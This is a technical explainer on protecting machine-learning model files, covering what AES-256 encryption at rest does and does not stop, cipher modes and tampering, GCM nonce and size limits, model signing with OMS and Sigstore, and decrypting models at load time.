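# Threats to Machine-Learning Model Files That Remain After AES-256 Encryption at Rest

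## What encryption at rest protects, and against whom

A trained machine-learning model is stored as one or more files containing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Depending on the format, the files may also contain the architecture (how the model's layers connect), settings, and program code. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, so many owners encrypt the files, often with AES-256, a cipher that makes data unreadable without a secret key. This protection of stored data, called encryption at rest, ends when software decrypts the files to use the model. The software then parses the contents and, with some formats, runs instructions contained in the files, which may be unsafe even if the files were encrypted with AES-256.

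### What a model file holds

In memory, a model consists of objects that refer to one another, such as layers, arrays of numbers and settings. Serialization converts these objects into bytes that can be stored on a disk or sent over a network. Deserialization rebuilds the objects from the bytes. The loader is the framework function that does this and returns a usable model. A saved model can include the architecture, the weights and the hyperparameters (settings that a developer chooses and training does not change), according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025).

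Formats differ in how much of this they store and how they represent it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) classifies the formats of the five most widely used frameworks by these two differences. One call to the loader can restore the whole model from a self-contained file, while other files need a separate model definition. A code-based file stores serialized code objects, and a data-based file describes the model in a notation such as JSON, a plain-text format of names and values. Most model files a defender will encounter belong to three families of format.

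Pickle is Python's built-in serialization format. PyTorch's standard save function uses it, and so do the traditional ways of saving a scikit-learn model. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects. An instruction can call a function that the file's author chose, so a model file can run code on the machine that loads it.

**Declarative archives.** A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive whose `config.json` describes the model's layers and how they nest. Skops, a library for scikit-learn models, uses a similar archive with a file called `schema.json`. The loader reads the description and builds the parts it names, so safety depends heavily on which names the loader accepts. A Keras archive may also contain code, because a Lambda layer can wrap arbitrary Python and store it as bytecode inside the JSON. Keras refuses to load that bytecode unless the user turns off safe mode. After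 testing loaders of this kind, Digregorio and colleagues concluded that the choice of file format cannot by itself guarantee a safe load.

**Tensor-only files.** A tensor is an array of numbers, and these files hold tensors plus a description of them. The main example is safetensors, which the model-sharing company Hugging Face released in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file has three parts in a fixed order:

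1. Eight bytes that hold an unsigned integer *n*, the length of the header.
2. A header of *n* bytes in JSON, which gives each tensor's name, data type, shape, and start and end position in the data.
3. The raw bytes of the tensors, one after another.

A file with a single 2 × 2 tensor named `w`, stored as 32-bit numbers, has the header `{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`, which is 57 characters long. The first eight bytes of the file encode the number 57, the header follows, and the last 16 bytes hold four numbers of four bytes each, for a total of 81 bytes without padding. The loader can look up where a tensor is and read only that part. Nothing in the layout can name a function to call. The layout also doesn't include the architecture, which has to come from other files and library code that have their own risks.

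GGUF is a single-file format for running language models locally. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that it too keeps its description separate from its tensors. But a GGUF file also contains settings and a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model receives.

### What AES-256 does to the file

AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, uses a key to turn plaintext (the readable data) into ciphertext, and the same key to turn it back. It scrambles each 16-byte block of data in a series of rounds, 14 when the key is 256 bits long. A mode of operation specifies how to apply AES to a file of many gigabytes, and the choice of mode determines whether decryption can detect a change to the ciphertext.

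A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. An attacker who tried a billion billion keys per second would need around 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right one. Even a 128-bit key would take about five trillion years. The best known quantum search method would reduce the work for a 256-bit key to roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still out of reach. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, calls AES-256 the de facto industry standard and treats it as resistant to quantum computers. A sensible attacker would therefore try to steal the key or the plaintext of a well-encrypted model rather than guess the key.

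Security engineers distinguish data at rest on a disk, data in transit across a network, and data in use in a computer's memory. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft from the US standards institute, lists the protection of each as a separate outcome. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure web connections, encrypts data in transit with its own keys, but only until the data reaches the receiving server. Ordinary processors and graphics chips compute on unencrypted numbers, so a model's weights must be available to them as plaintext while the model runs. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing directly on encrypted data, would avoid this, but Zhu and colleagues report that a single pass takes several minutes for a model of about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

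"Encrypted at rest" can also refer to either full-disk or file-level encryption, which protect against different attackers. With full-disk encryption, the operating system automatically decrypts the file for every program that has permission to read it. This protects the model from a thief who removes the drive, but not from an intruder who copies the file through the running system. With file-level encryption, the file stays encrypted until a program that has the key decrypts it, so the intruder also gets only ciphertext. Saying that a model is encrypted is therefore ambiguous unless the type is specified. The table below assumes file-level encryption, with the key stored away from the file.

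### Five attackers

| Attacker | Does AES-256 stop the attack? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who steals the disk or copies the file | Yes | The attacker has ciphertext and no key, and searching for the key is infeasible. |
| Someone who can alter the stored ciphertext | Only in part | Secrecy holds. Detecting the change takes authenticated encryption or a signature, and no cipher prevents deletion. |
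| The author of a malicious model that its owner then encrypts | No | Decryption returns the malicious file exactly as it was. |
| An insider who holds the key | No | The insider decrypts the file as any authorized user would. |
| Someone who controls the machine where the file is decrypted | No | The plaintext, and often the key, passes through memory that the attacker can read. |

AES-256 encryption at rest is well suited to protecting a model file against theft. CryptoTensors, an encrypted extension of safetensors, is designed for this threat. Zhu and colleagues assume an adversary who has the complete file and can inspect it with any tool but lacks the keys. They leave the protection of the key server and of key distribution out of scope. A thief without the keys can still estimate the model's size, because ciphertext is about as long as the plaintext. An encrypted file of 14 gigabytes,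 for example, probably holds about seven billion weights at two bytes each. CryptoTensors also encrypts only the tensors and leaves the header readable, which exposes their names, shapes and data types. A knowledgeable reader can work out much of the architecture from these. The header is left readable so that software can find a single tensor and load it on demand. If it were encrypted, the software would have to decrypt the entire file first. The exposed header matters little for a model built on a public architecture, but whole-file encryption is safer for a company that keeps its architecture secret, even though the model loads more slowly.

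An attacker can alter an encrypted model file without the key. If nothing checks the file's integrity, the decrypting program may accept the altered file and pass the result to the loader. Protection against tampering therefore depends on whether the encryption mode detects changes and whether the file is signed.

The malicious author is the attacker whom owners most easily forget. Suppose a company downloads a pickle-based model from a public hub, encrypts it the same afternoon with AES-256, and locks the key in dedicated hardware. Months later a production service fetches the key, decrypts the file and loads it. Whatever the author put in the file then runs with the rights of that service. The encryption worked perfectly throughout. A cipher has to satisfy one equation for every key *K* and every file *M*:

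D(*K*, E(*K*, *M*)) = *M*

Here E is encryption and D is decryption. The equation also holds when *M* is harmful, and a cipher that altered such files would be broken. Encryption can make matters slightly worse, since a malware scanner can't recognize malware in the stored ciphertext, which looks like random data.

An insider with the key can decrypt and copy the model. They can also encrypt a doctored model under the same key, so the replacement passes any check that relies only on that key. Moving the key into a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them on request, makes the key hard to steal. It does less against someone authorized to request decryption, because the device will return the plaintext or the means to get it. The useful controls against such a person are limits on who can request decryption, a second person's approval, and logs of the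 requests.

An attacker who controls the machine that decrypts the model can get the plaintext without any authorization. The attacker waits for the legitimate service to decrypt the model, then reads it from memory or copies any temporary plaintext file the service writes to disk.

A longer key would not help in any of these last three cases. Each extra bit doubles the work of searching for an unknown key, but none of these attackers needs to search for one. The malicious author never works with the ciphertext, the insider already has the key, and the intruder on the machine collects the plaintext after someone else has used the key to decrypt it.

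### What official guidance recommends

The most direct official recommendation to encrypt models is in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the NSA wrote with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organizations encrypt weights, outputs and logs at rest and keep the keys in a hardware security module. For archived releases, it recommends storing the keys and the encrypted models in different locations. It also recommends limiting access to the weights to a small set of privileged users under two-person control, which is relevant to the insider in the table.

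In the same document, the agencies warn that models are software and may contain malicious code. They advise inspecting a model in a secure development zone before running it in the enterprise environment, using approved AI-specific scanners where these exist, and running it in production inside hardened containers or virtual machines. As an example of confirming a file's origin and integrity, the NSA suggests encrypting safetensors files to protect "their integrity and confidentiality". Any sound encryption mode provides confidentiality, but only an authenticated mode also provides integrity, and neither property establishes whether the original file was benign.

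The 2025 guidance on AI data extends the encryption advice to data in transit and during processing. For foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on), the NSA concentrates on training data and says developers should certify that it contained no known compromised material. This is sensible, but a model trained on clean data can still arrive in a file with a malicious payload.

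The newest joint guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, is more specific about loading models. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre carries the March 2026 edition, which revises a text that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published the previous October. The guidance describes a "model serialisation attack", in which someone adds malicious code while packaging a model and posts the file online, and the code runs when a user loads it. It recommends formats that hold only weights or cannot execute code, together with the safe-loading options that frameworks offer, and states that these measures rarely have significant downsides. Casey and colleagues, however, found developers on public forums reporting loading errors and models that performed worse after conversion to safetensors. Forum posts over-represent problems, so these complaints are a weak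 reason to stay with pickle.

NCSC-NZ also cautions that checksums and digital signatures verify a file only against its source, so they cannot reveal changes made before the file was published. The malicious author in the table exploits this limitation. The NCSC-NZ publication gives no encryption advice and refers readers to the separate guidance on AI data, so an organization has to combine the documents itself.

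In its draft profile, NIST gives protecting data at rest its highest proposed priority for securing AI systems. It separately tells organizations not to allow automatic download or execution of code from any system, and to scan all software and vet its source. Loading an unvetted pickle file without restrictions would seem to break that rule, however well the owner encrypted the file.

NIST is developing more detailed controls. In a draft outline for predictive AI systems, NIST (2026) proposes protection of information at rest, malicious code protection and process isolation as separate controls. NIST had planned a first public draft by the middle of 2026, but the project page for its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still has only a concept paper and the outline. The page was updated on October 20, 2026 to reflect the federal government's new term for AI.

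## Encrypting and signing the file so that changes are detected

The label "AES-256" doesn't specify the mode of operation, so one product with that label may reject a model file in which a single bit has changed, while another may decrypt the file without an error.

### Four modes and a flipped bit

Model owners are most likely to come across the modes CTR, CBC, XTS and GCM. Only GCM detects changes.

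In counter (CTR) mode, the program uses AES to encrypt a series of counter values, producing a keystream of random-looking bytes as long as the file. It then XORs the file with the keystream, which flips a bit of the file wherever the keystream has a 1. To decrypt, the program generates the same keystream and flips the same bits back. Each bit of the ciphertext therefore affects exactly one bit of the decrypted file.

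Suppose a weight of 0.5 is stored in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The keystream at that position is A9C4 in hexadecimal, and an attacker flips the second bit of the ciphertext.

| Value | Hexadecimal | Sign, exponent, fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Original weight, 0.5 | 3F00 | 0 01111110 0000000 |
| Keystream | A9C4 | 1 01010011 1000100 |
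| Ciphertext | 96C4 | 1 00101101 1000100 |
| Altered ciphertext | D6C4 | 1 10101101 1000100 |
| Decrypted weight, about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 7F00 | 0 11111110 0000000 |

Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent field from 126 to 254. Since bfloat16 subtracts 127 from that field, the weight changes from 2⁻¹ to 2¹²⁷. The decrypting program raises no error, because CTR mode can decrypt any ciphertext. A safetensors loader would also accept the file, since its header and length are unchanged. The model would probably start producing nonsense, so somebody would notice. Flipping the sign bit instead would turn 0.5 into −0.5, which is much harder to spot.

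An attacker doesn't need the key or the keystream to alter a CTR-encrypted file. Dworkin (2007) points out in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, the NIST standard for GCM, that someone who knows what part of a CTR-encrypted message contains can change that part into anything of the same length. Much of a model file is easy to guess, because its header follows a public format and a model fine-tuned from public weights may include unchanged layers.

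CBC, or cipher block chaining, mixes each block of plaintext with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it. The first block has no predecessor, so the program mixes it with an extra value, the initialization vector (IV). Decryption of block *i* is:

Pᵢ = D(*K*, Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

where P is plaintext, C is ciphertext and ⊕ is XOR. If an attacker flips a bit in block *i* − 1 of the ciphertext, the same bit flips in block *i* of the plaintext, and block *i* − 1 turns into 16 random bytes. In a bfloat16 model, those bytes are eight random weights. There is about a 99 percent chance that at least one of the eight will be larger than a million or not a valid number, so tampering with weights in CBC mode tends to break the model visibly. But the decryption itself still reports nothing, and an attacker who can change the IV can alter the first block without any damage elsewhere.

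XTS is the usual mode for full-disk encryption, including in Windows since Windows 10. It encrypts each 16-byte block separately, based on the block's position on the disk. Changing a bit of the ciphertext randomizes the decrypted contents of that block and leaves the others intact. An attacker can also restore an older ciphertext block to its original position, and it will decrypt to its older contents. XTS can't store an authentication tag because the ciphertext of a disk sector has to fit in that sector.

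If a file is encrypted without a cryptographic integrity check, an attacker may be able to change the ciphertext so that it still decrypts to something usable. *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Mouha and Dworkin, 2024) reviews the modes for NIST. Its public draft mentions numerous incorrect statements in online forums that a damaged ciphertext can't be usefully decrypted. The draft cites work by Fujita and colleagues, who modified CBC-encrypted programs so that the decrypted versions allowed arbitrary code execution. A simple checksum inside the plaintext doesn't solve the problem, because it catches random errors but an attacker can plan around it, as happened with version 1.5 of the remote-login protocol SSH. NIST concludes that nobody should use CBC or CTR without a cryptographic integrity check, and TLS 1.3 dropped every mode that lacks one.

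GCM, or Galois/Counter Mode, adds that check to CTR. It works as follows:

1. The program encrypts a block of zeros to get a secret value, *H*.
2. It builds a starting counter block, J₀, from a nonce (a number that must never repeat under the same key) and encrypts the file in CTR mode from the next counter value onward.
3. It divides the ciphertext, any extra data it has to protect, and their lengths into 16-byte blocks X₁ to Xₘ, and computes S = X₁·Hᵐ ⊕ X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·H. The multiplication takes place in a finite field with 2¹²⁸ elements.
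4. The authentication tag is S ⊕ E(*K*, J₀), usually kept at its full 128 bits.

On decryption, the program recomputes the tag and returns the plaintext only if it matches the stored tag. If the attacker from the CTR example flips the same bit, S changes by an amount that depends on *H*, so the attacker cannot work out how to adjust the tag. According to Dworkin, an attempt to forge a message of *n* blocks with a *t*-bit tag succeeds with probability roughly *n*/2ᵗ. For the longest message GCM allows and a 128-bit tag, this is about 1 in 2⁹⁶.

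When the check fails, the cryptographic library returns an error. The error means that the ciphertext, nonce, tag or extra data is not authentic, but it does not identify the cause. A failing disk or the wrong key will produce the same error as an attack. The service should stop and log the failure. If it instead falls back on an unencrypted copy, an attacker can trigger the fallback by flipping any bit.

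### Judging the OpenVINO sample

OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, stores a model as an `.xml` file with the architecture and a `.bin` file with the weights. OpenVINO's *Model Security* (2023) includes sample code that encrypts both files with AES-128 in CBC mode. The sample uses the 16-character string "openvino encrypt" as both the key and the IV. A C++ program that contains this string decrypts the files into memory and compiles the model.

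A random 128-bit key would be safe, but a string of 16 lowercase letters and spaces has at most about 2⁷⁶ possible values (27¹⁶), and far fewer if it must be an English phrase. A developer who copies the sample unchanged encrypts the model with a published key. Substituting another phrase still leaves the key in the source code and the compiled program, where an intruder can look for it.

Using the key as the IV is a separate mistake. Programs normally store the IV openly next to the ciphertext, which here would reveal the key. Even if the IV is hidden, an attacker who can choose what gets encrypted can recover it, according to the NIST draft. A fixed IV also gives two versions of the `.bin` file identical ciphertext up to the block with the first changed weight, so a thief with both can see how much of the beginning stayed the same.

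The sample has no tag, so it can't detect tampering with either file. It also doesn't check the padding, the filler bytes that complete the last block in CBC mode, though such a check would catch some accidental damage. An attacker who can write to the disk could alter the architecture description as well as the weights, and the program would try to compile the result.

OpenVINO presents the code as a simple example and says that the toolkit provides no encryption or authentication and that the method protects the model only on disk. The OpenVINO documentation tells users to follow cryptography best practices. The sample shows how to load a model from memory without writing the plaintext to disk, but it's a poor template for protecting a model. *Encrypt Your Dataset and Train Your Model with It Directly*, on the same OpenVINO blog, has a better pattern. It uses a ready-made scheme called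 Fernet with a randomly generated key. Fernet also relies on AES-128 in CBC mode, but it uses a new IV each time and adds a keyed hash that reveals any change.

### The layout and limits of a GCM file

A GCM-encrypted model needs little besides the ciphertext. The encryption module of *oxionnx 0.1.3*, a library for running models in the ONNX format, writes this layout:

nonce (12 bytes) ‖ ciphertext (as long as the model) ‖ tag (16 bytes)

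The 28 extra bytes are negligible for a file of many gigabytes. The nonce and the tag can be public. GCM also accepts additional authenticated data, which the tag covers but GCM doesn't encrypt. A model's name and version number are good candidates because software can then read them without the key, but an attacker can't change them undetected.

The greatest danger in using GCM is repeating a nonce under the same key. The keystream is then the same for both files, and it cancels out when someone combines the two ciphertexts:

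C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

If a company encrypts a public base model and its own fine-tuned version with the same key and nonce, a thief who copies both files can read the private model without learning the key. The thief XORs the two files together, then XORs the result with the public weights. The thief can probably also work out *H* and forge tags, which would defeat the integrity protection. Dworkin calls keeping nonces unique almost as important as keeping the key secret.

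For randomly chosen nonces, the standard allows at most 2³² (about four billion) encryptions per key, which keeps the chance of a repeat below 1 in 2³². Few model owners will come near that limit, so repeats are more likely to come from programming errors, such as a hard-coded nonce or a counter that restarts after a power failure. The simplest precaution is to use a new random key for every version of the model, because nonces only have to differ under the same key. Bitwarden's *aes_gcm.rs*, part of a password manager's source code, likewise calls for a new key for each message or small set of messages. A system that must encrypt huge numbers of files under one key can use XAES-256-GCM, a variant with a longer nonce that allows about 2⁸⁰ random nonces at the same level of risk, according to Bitwarden's *xaes_256_gcm.rs*.

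GCM also limits the size of a file encrypted under one nonce. Its 32-bit block counter repeats after 2³² blocks of 16 bytes, or 64 GiB, and the standard sets the limit two blocks lower, at 2³⁹ − 256 bits (64 GiB minus 32 bytes). Past this limit, the keystream would repeat within the file, with the same result as reusing a nonce.

At two bytes per weight, the limit is about 34.4 billion weights. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 60 GiB and fits. A model with 70 billion takes up about 130 GiB, so its owner has to split it into at least three pieces and encrypt each with its own nonce.

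These limits date from 2007 and still apply. NIST is revising the standard, but its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (June 1, 2026) did not include a draft. NIST has decided to remove tags shorter than 96 bits. It also proposes a wider version of GCM, called wGCM, based on a cipher related to AES that has 256-bit blocks. The proposed 64-bit block counter would in effect remove the size limit for model files, but for now owners of large models still have to split them.

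### Why the pieces need numbers

Giving each piece of a split file its own tag does not by itself tie the pieces together. An attacker without the key can delete the last piece, repeat one, or replace one with a piece from an older version encrypted under the same key, and every tag will still verify. A single tag over the whole file would detect these changes.

Reordering is a particular risk when the program encrypts each tensor separately, since many layers of a language model have tensors of identical shape. An attacker could swap the encrypted tensors of two layers, along with their nonces and tags. If all the tensors share a key, the model loads normally and computes the wrong thing. (CryptoTensors guards against this with a separate key for each tensor and a signature on the header that records which is which.)

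The remedy is to put each piece's place in the whole into the additional authenticated data. For a model in three pieces, this could be:

- model A, version 5, piece 1 of 3
- model A, version 5, piece 2 of 3
- model A, version 5, piece 3 of 3

The decrypting program must determine what should be at each position itself, rather than rely on a label stored with the piece. If it expects piece 2 and receives piece 3, the tag check fails. The total matters because a program that checked only the piece numbers could accept the first two pieces as a complete model. The program must also load nothing until all three pieces have arrived. Dworkin recommends the same approach for network messages, where a sequence number in the authenticated data reveals missing or out-of-order messages.

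Splitting the file into small pieces helps even when the model is under the limit. A program should not use any plaintext until it has checked the tag, so with a single 60 GiB piece it must either hold everything in memory or read the file twice. With pieces of, say, 64 MiB, it can check and decrypt each piece in turn.

### What a signature adds to a tag

A valid tag shows that someone with the key produced these bytes and that nobody without the key has changed them since, but it doesn't show which key holder produced them. GCM uses the same key to create and check tags, so any insider or server with the key to decrypt a model can also replace it. If a company runs a model on 200 servers, an intruder could do this from any of them.

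Many key management services let the owner give the release system permission to encrypt and the servers permission only to decrypt, but this doesn't stop an intruder on a server from substituting a different model. The key service normally handles only keys, because sending it a whole model would be too slow. A data key encrypts the model, and the key service uses a master key to encrypt the data key, which the owner stores next to the file. When the service decrypts the data key for a server, the server receives it in plaintext. An intruder on that server can use it to encrypt a different model and store the result beside the original encrypted data key, without needing permission to encrypt with the master key. Separate permissions are still worthwhile because they stop a server from encrypting new data keys with the master key and make the logs easier to interpret.

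With a digital signature, the release system signs the model file with a private key that no server has, and the servers check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who takes over a server can read the model and the public key but can't sign a replacement. Signing keys also need less exposure than decryption keys, because a release system might sign once a month, while servers decrypt the model every time they restart.

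Checking the signature protects the model only if the server has good reason to trust the public key. If the server takes the key from the same folder as the model, an attacker can replace the model, sign it with a new private key and leave the matching public key in the folder. The trusted key has to reach the server by another route, for example in its base image or a protected configuration. A familiar model name also doesn't establish who published the file. In the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast interview *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac describes multiple Hugging Face accounts that offer Llama models. One belongs to Meta, which makes Llama, and others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious models to demonstrate this.

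### Signing the plaintext and checking it in time

The owner can sign the model before or after encrypting it. A signature on the ciphertext lets a storage system reject altered files without having the key. But it stops being valid when the owner re-encrypts the model under a new key, and it doesn't directly identify the model the loader receives. Bitwarden notes that AES-GCM lacks key commitment, so a person who knows two keys can construct one ciphertext that decrypts without an error under both, to two different files. A reviewer with one key could then approve a harmless model while a server with the other key loads something else. A signature on the plaintext prevents this substitution and stays valid when the key changes.

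The signature should cover a cryptographic hash of the file, such as SHA-256, because nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash. Signing only the GCM tags would not be enough, since someone who knows the key also knows *H* and can construct a different ciphertext with the same tag by adjusting one block.

Plaintext signatures have one drawback for secret models. If the hashes are readable, anyone with a candidate file can test whether it matches, and could discover, for example, that a "proprietary" model is an unmodified public one. The owner can prevent this by encrypting the list of hashes along with the model.

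The order of operations on the server matters as much as the cryptography:

1. Decrypt each piece and check its tag, and stop at the first failure.
2. Verify the signature with the trusted public key.
3. Hash the decrypted files and compare them with the signed hashes.
4. Call the loader on those same bytes.

The server has to check the signature before deserializing the file because some formats can run code while the loader is reading it. A later check may run in a process that the attacker already controls. The loader must also receive the same bytes that the server verified. If the server checks a plaintext file on a shared disk and the loader then reads that file again, somebody could replace it in between. Maruseac describes one practical alternative, in which users verify a model once after downloading it and keep it in storage that nobody can modify.

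### When an attacker restores an old version

A model's signature normally stays valid after a newer version comes out. Suppose version 3 of a model has a flaw that attackers can exploit, and the company fixes it in version 4. An attacker with write access to the storage could then replace version 4 with the encrypted version 3, along with its tags and signature. Every check would pass because the company did encrypt and sign version 3. Dworkin notes that GCM doesn't inherently prevent this kind of replay.

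A version number inside the signed data is necessary, but it only helps if the server has a record of which version to expect, stored where the attacker can't change it. The strictest method is to record the exact hash of the approved release in the deployment configuration. Alternatively, each server can store the highest version it has accepted and refuse anything lower, but a newly installed server has no earlier version to compare against. Operators sometimes need to return to an older version, for instance when a release performs badly. With a recorded hash, they can do this by changing the configuration, which leaves a trace and can require a second person's approval.

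Retiring keys can also help. If the key service can no longer release the data key for version 3, nobody can load that version from storage. This works when each version has a key that the owner can disable separately. If one master key protects the data keys of all versions and those data keys are stored beside the files, disabling the master key would disable every version at once.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing specification

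A model usually consists of several files, so signing each one separately would leave the same gap as separate tags on pieces. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard signature format that treats all the files as a unit. The signing tool hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the whole manifest. The verifier recomputes the hashes, and verification fails if any file has been altered, removed or added.

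OMS stores the signature in a separate file, so it leaves the model unchanged and works with any model format. According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the reference tool, this file contains an envelope holding the signed statement and its signature, along with the material needed to verify them. Since OMS works on ordinary files, an owner can sign the plaintext model and then encrypt it together with the signature file.

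OMS supports ordinary key pairs, company-issued certificates and hardware security devices, but Maruseac recommends Sigstore because developers don't have to look after a long-lived private key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how it would work during training. The training job proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a transparency log. A company that monitors the log can notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name, but the log can't prevent the signing. Companies that don't want to publish records of their internal models can run a private Sigstore instance.

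With Sigstore, users verify a signature against a trusted identity instead of a trusted public key. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to verify them against the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and a named identity provider. Without that check, a valid signature would show only that someone with an account had signed the model. IBM's command also skips `.git` and `.gitattributes`, which belong to the download tool. An attacker can change skipped files without invalidating the signature, so the list of them should be short and the loader should never read them.

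Adoption is further along among publishers than among the tools that load models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used OMS to sign all its own models in the NGC Catalog since March 2025. On Kaggle, a platform for sharing data and models, the upload library generates a signature and Kaggle's servers verify it, according to Maruseac. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a component that validates models on clusters running Kubernetes, software for managing containers.

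Machine-learning frameworks don't yet verify signatures automatically. Google (2025) announced plans to build signing into them, but OpenSSF's July 2026 interview with Maruseac still described checks by PyTorch and JAX before loading as a future possibility. Tools such as Ollama, which download a model in the background the first time a user runs it, don't yet support OMS either. A company that wants protection now has to run the verification tool itself and make sure that no model reaches the loader unverified.

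The format is also still changing. Version 1.0 of the tool, released in April 2025, caused compatibility problems for early adopters who had used test formats. Version 1.1 added support for hardware keys around October. For version 2, the developers want to combine several signed claims in one file, such as a test score or a statement that one model is a compressed version of another. Their initial proposal put each claim on its own line, but Maruseac acknowledges that someone could delete a line. The remaining lines would still verify, as would the remaining pieces of a truncated model if nothing authenticates the number of pieces.

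### Signed but harmful

A signature can't make a harmful model safe. A pickle file with a malicious payload still passes verification if its author signed it, and so does a model corrupted before signing. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training by tampering with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. The job restarted from the bad checkpoint and produced a less accurate model. If the training system had signed its checkpoints and verified them on restart, it could have caught a change made in storage, but not sabotage by someone who controlled the training job, since that job would have signed the result.

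Maruseac also says that looking at a model's weights can't reveal whether it is malicious, and that users find out only when they run it. That is fair for harmful behavior trained into the weights, but too pessimistic for code hidden in the file, which a scanner can often find without running it. An organization that downloads models should therefore inspect each one before signing it, and record what the inspection covered. If it signs every model on arrival, its servers will accept a malicious download just as they would a model it trained itself.

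## How frameworks decrypt a model at load time

Before a framework can load an encrypted model, some program has to decrypt it. The storage system can do this for everyone with permission to read the file, an application can do it just before calling the loader, or the loading library can take the key and do it itself. The choice determines who sees the key and who can obtain a readable copy of the model.

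### Storage that decrypts for every authorized reader

Full-disk encryption and the standard encryption in cloud storage are transparent to programs, which read and write ordinary files while the storage system encrypts and decrypts them. The loader needs no changes and the developer never handles a key. Amazon's S3 storage service has encrypted every new file with AES-256 by default since January 2023, so a model stored there is encrypted at rest even if its owner did nothing to encrypt it.

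With full-disk encryption, the operating system gets the key when someone unlocks the disk and keeps it in memory until shutdown. A backup program running during that time therefore reads the model file as plaintext, and it sends a readable copy to the backup server unless the backup has its own encryption.

Cloud storage can use a separate data key for each file and keep the master key in a key management service. An upload and a later download then work as follows:

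1. The storage service asks the key service for a new data key and receives it in two forms, plaintext and encrypted with the master key.
2. The storage service encrypts the model with the plaintext data key, stores the encrypted data key next to the model, and erases the plaintext one.
3. When someone requests the model, the storage service checks their permissions and sends the encrypted data key to the key service.
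4. The key service decrypts the data key. The master key never leaves the key service.
5. The storage service decrypts the model and sends it to the reader over a TLS connection.

When the storage provider manages the encryption key, it decrypts the model file before sending it, so the program loading the model never handles the key. An intruder who has stolen that program's credentials receives the same plaintext. The encryption protects the model if someone steals a disk from the provider's data center, but credentials leak far more often than disks are stolen.

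The storage service also encrypts files transparently on write. If an intruder with upload permission replaces a model with a malicious one, the service encrypts the replacement under the company's own master key, and an audit will list it as encrypted. The service may use an authenticated mode, but its authentication tag only reveals changes made directly on the provider's disks, not files replaced through the service itself.

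Owners can improve on the default by choosing a master key that they control. On S3, a reader then needs permission to use the key as well as permission to read the file. If someone makes a bucket public by mistake, anonymous requests for the model fail, whereas with Amazon's default keys S3 would return a readable copy. The owner can also disable the key in an emergency and see its use in the logs.

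A defender can check whether storage encryption protects a particular model against stolen credentials by using the server's credentials to download the file to another machine and looking at the first few bytes. A recent PyTorch file is a ZIP archive, so it starts with the letters "PK", and a safetensors file has an opening brace after its eight-byte header length. If those characters are visible, anyone who steals the credentials can read the model.

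### Decrypting into a memory buffer

An application can instead store only ciphertext and decrypt the file itself. An attacker who steals the storage credentials then can't read the model without the key. The application decrypts the whole file into memory and passes the buffer to the loader, so the plaintext need not be written to disk.

PyTorch's `torch.load` function accepts a file-like object in place of a file name, which makes this short to write. For a file with the GCM layout of nonce, ciphertext and tag, the code could be:

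```python
sealed = memoryview(open("model.pt.enc", "rb").read())
plain = AESGCM(key).decrypt(sealed[:12], sealed[12:], b"model A, version 5")
del sealed
weights = torch.load(io.BytesIO(plain), weights_only=True)
```

The second line raises an exception if the tag doesn't match, so altered data never reaches `torch.load`. A signature check on `plain` belongs just before the last line. The `weights_only` setting restricts what the file can do during loading.

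This approach is hard to use with large models. The code holds the ciphertext and the plaintext in memory at the same time, then the plaintext and the finished tensors, so a 16-gigabyte model needs about 32 gigabytes of memory at its peak, or 48 if the developer omits the `del` line. The Python library that provides `AESGCM` also can't encrypt more than about two gigabytes in one call, so developers have to split larger models into pieces, even though GCM's own limit is much higher.

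OpenVINO's 2024 documentation recommends the same pattern. The application decrypts the architecture and the weights into two temporary buffers and passes both to the `read_model` function. This doesn't work for ONNX models that keep their weights in a separate file, because OpenVINO can't read such external weights from memory. ONNX files are limited to two gigabytes, so larger models need external weights. Their owners have to convert them to OpenVINO's own format first or write the decrypted weights to disk.

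The OpenVINO sample gets its password from a user. That suits a desktop program, but a server that restarts unattended has to get the password or key from somewhere it can reach without a person. A common mistake is to store it in a file next to the model.

Unity, a game engine, decrypts the model as a stream. The sample code in Unity's *Encrypt a model* opens the encrypted file, reads the initialization vector from its start, and wraps the rest in a stream that decrypts data as it is read. `ModelLoader.Load` then reads the model from this stream. This saves memory because the whole plaintext doesn't have to be held in one buffer. The sample has no authentication tag, so the loader would start parsing an altered file like any other.

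Safe streaming requires splitting the file into pieces that each have their own tag. With only one tag at the end, the loader would already have parsed the rest of the file before it could check the tag.

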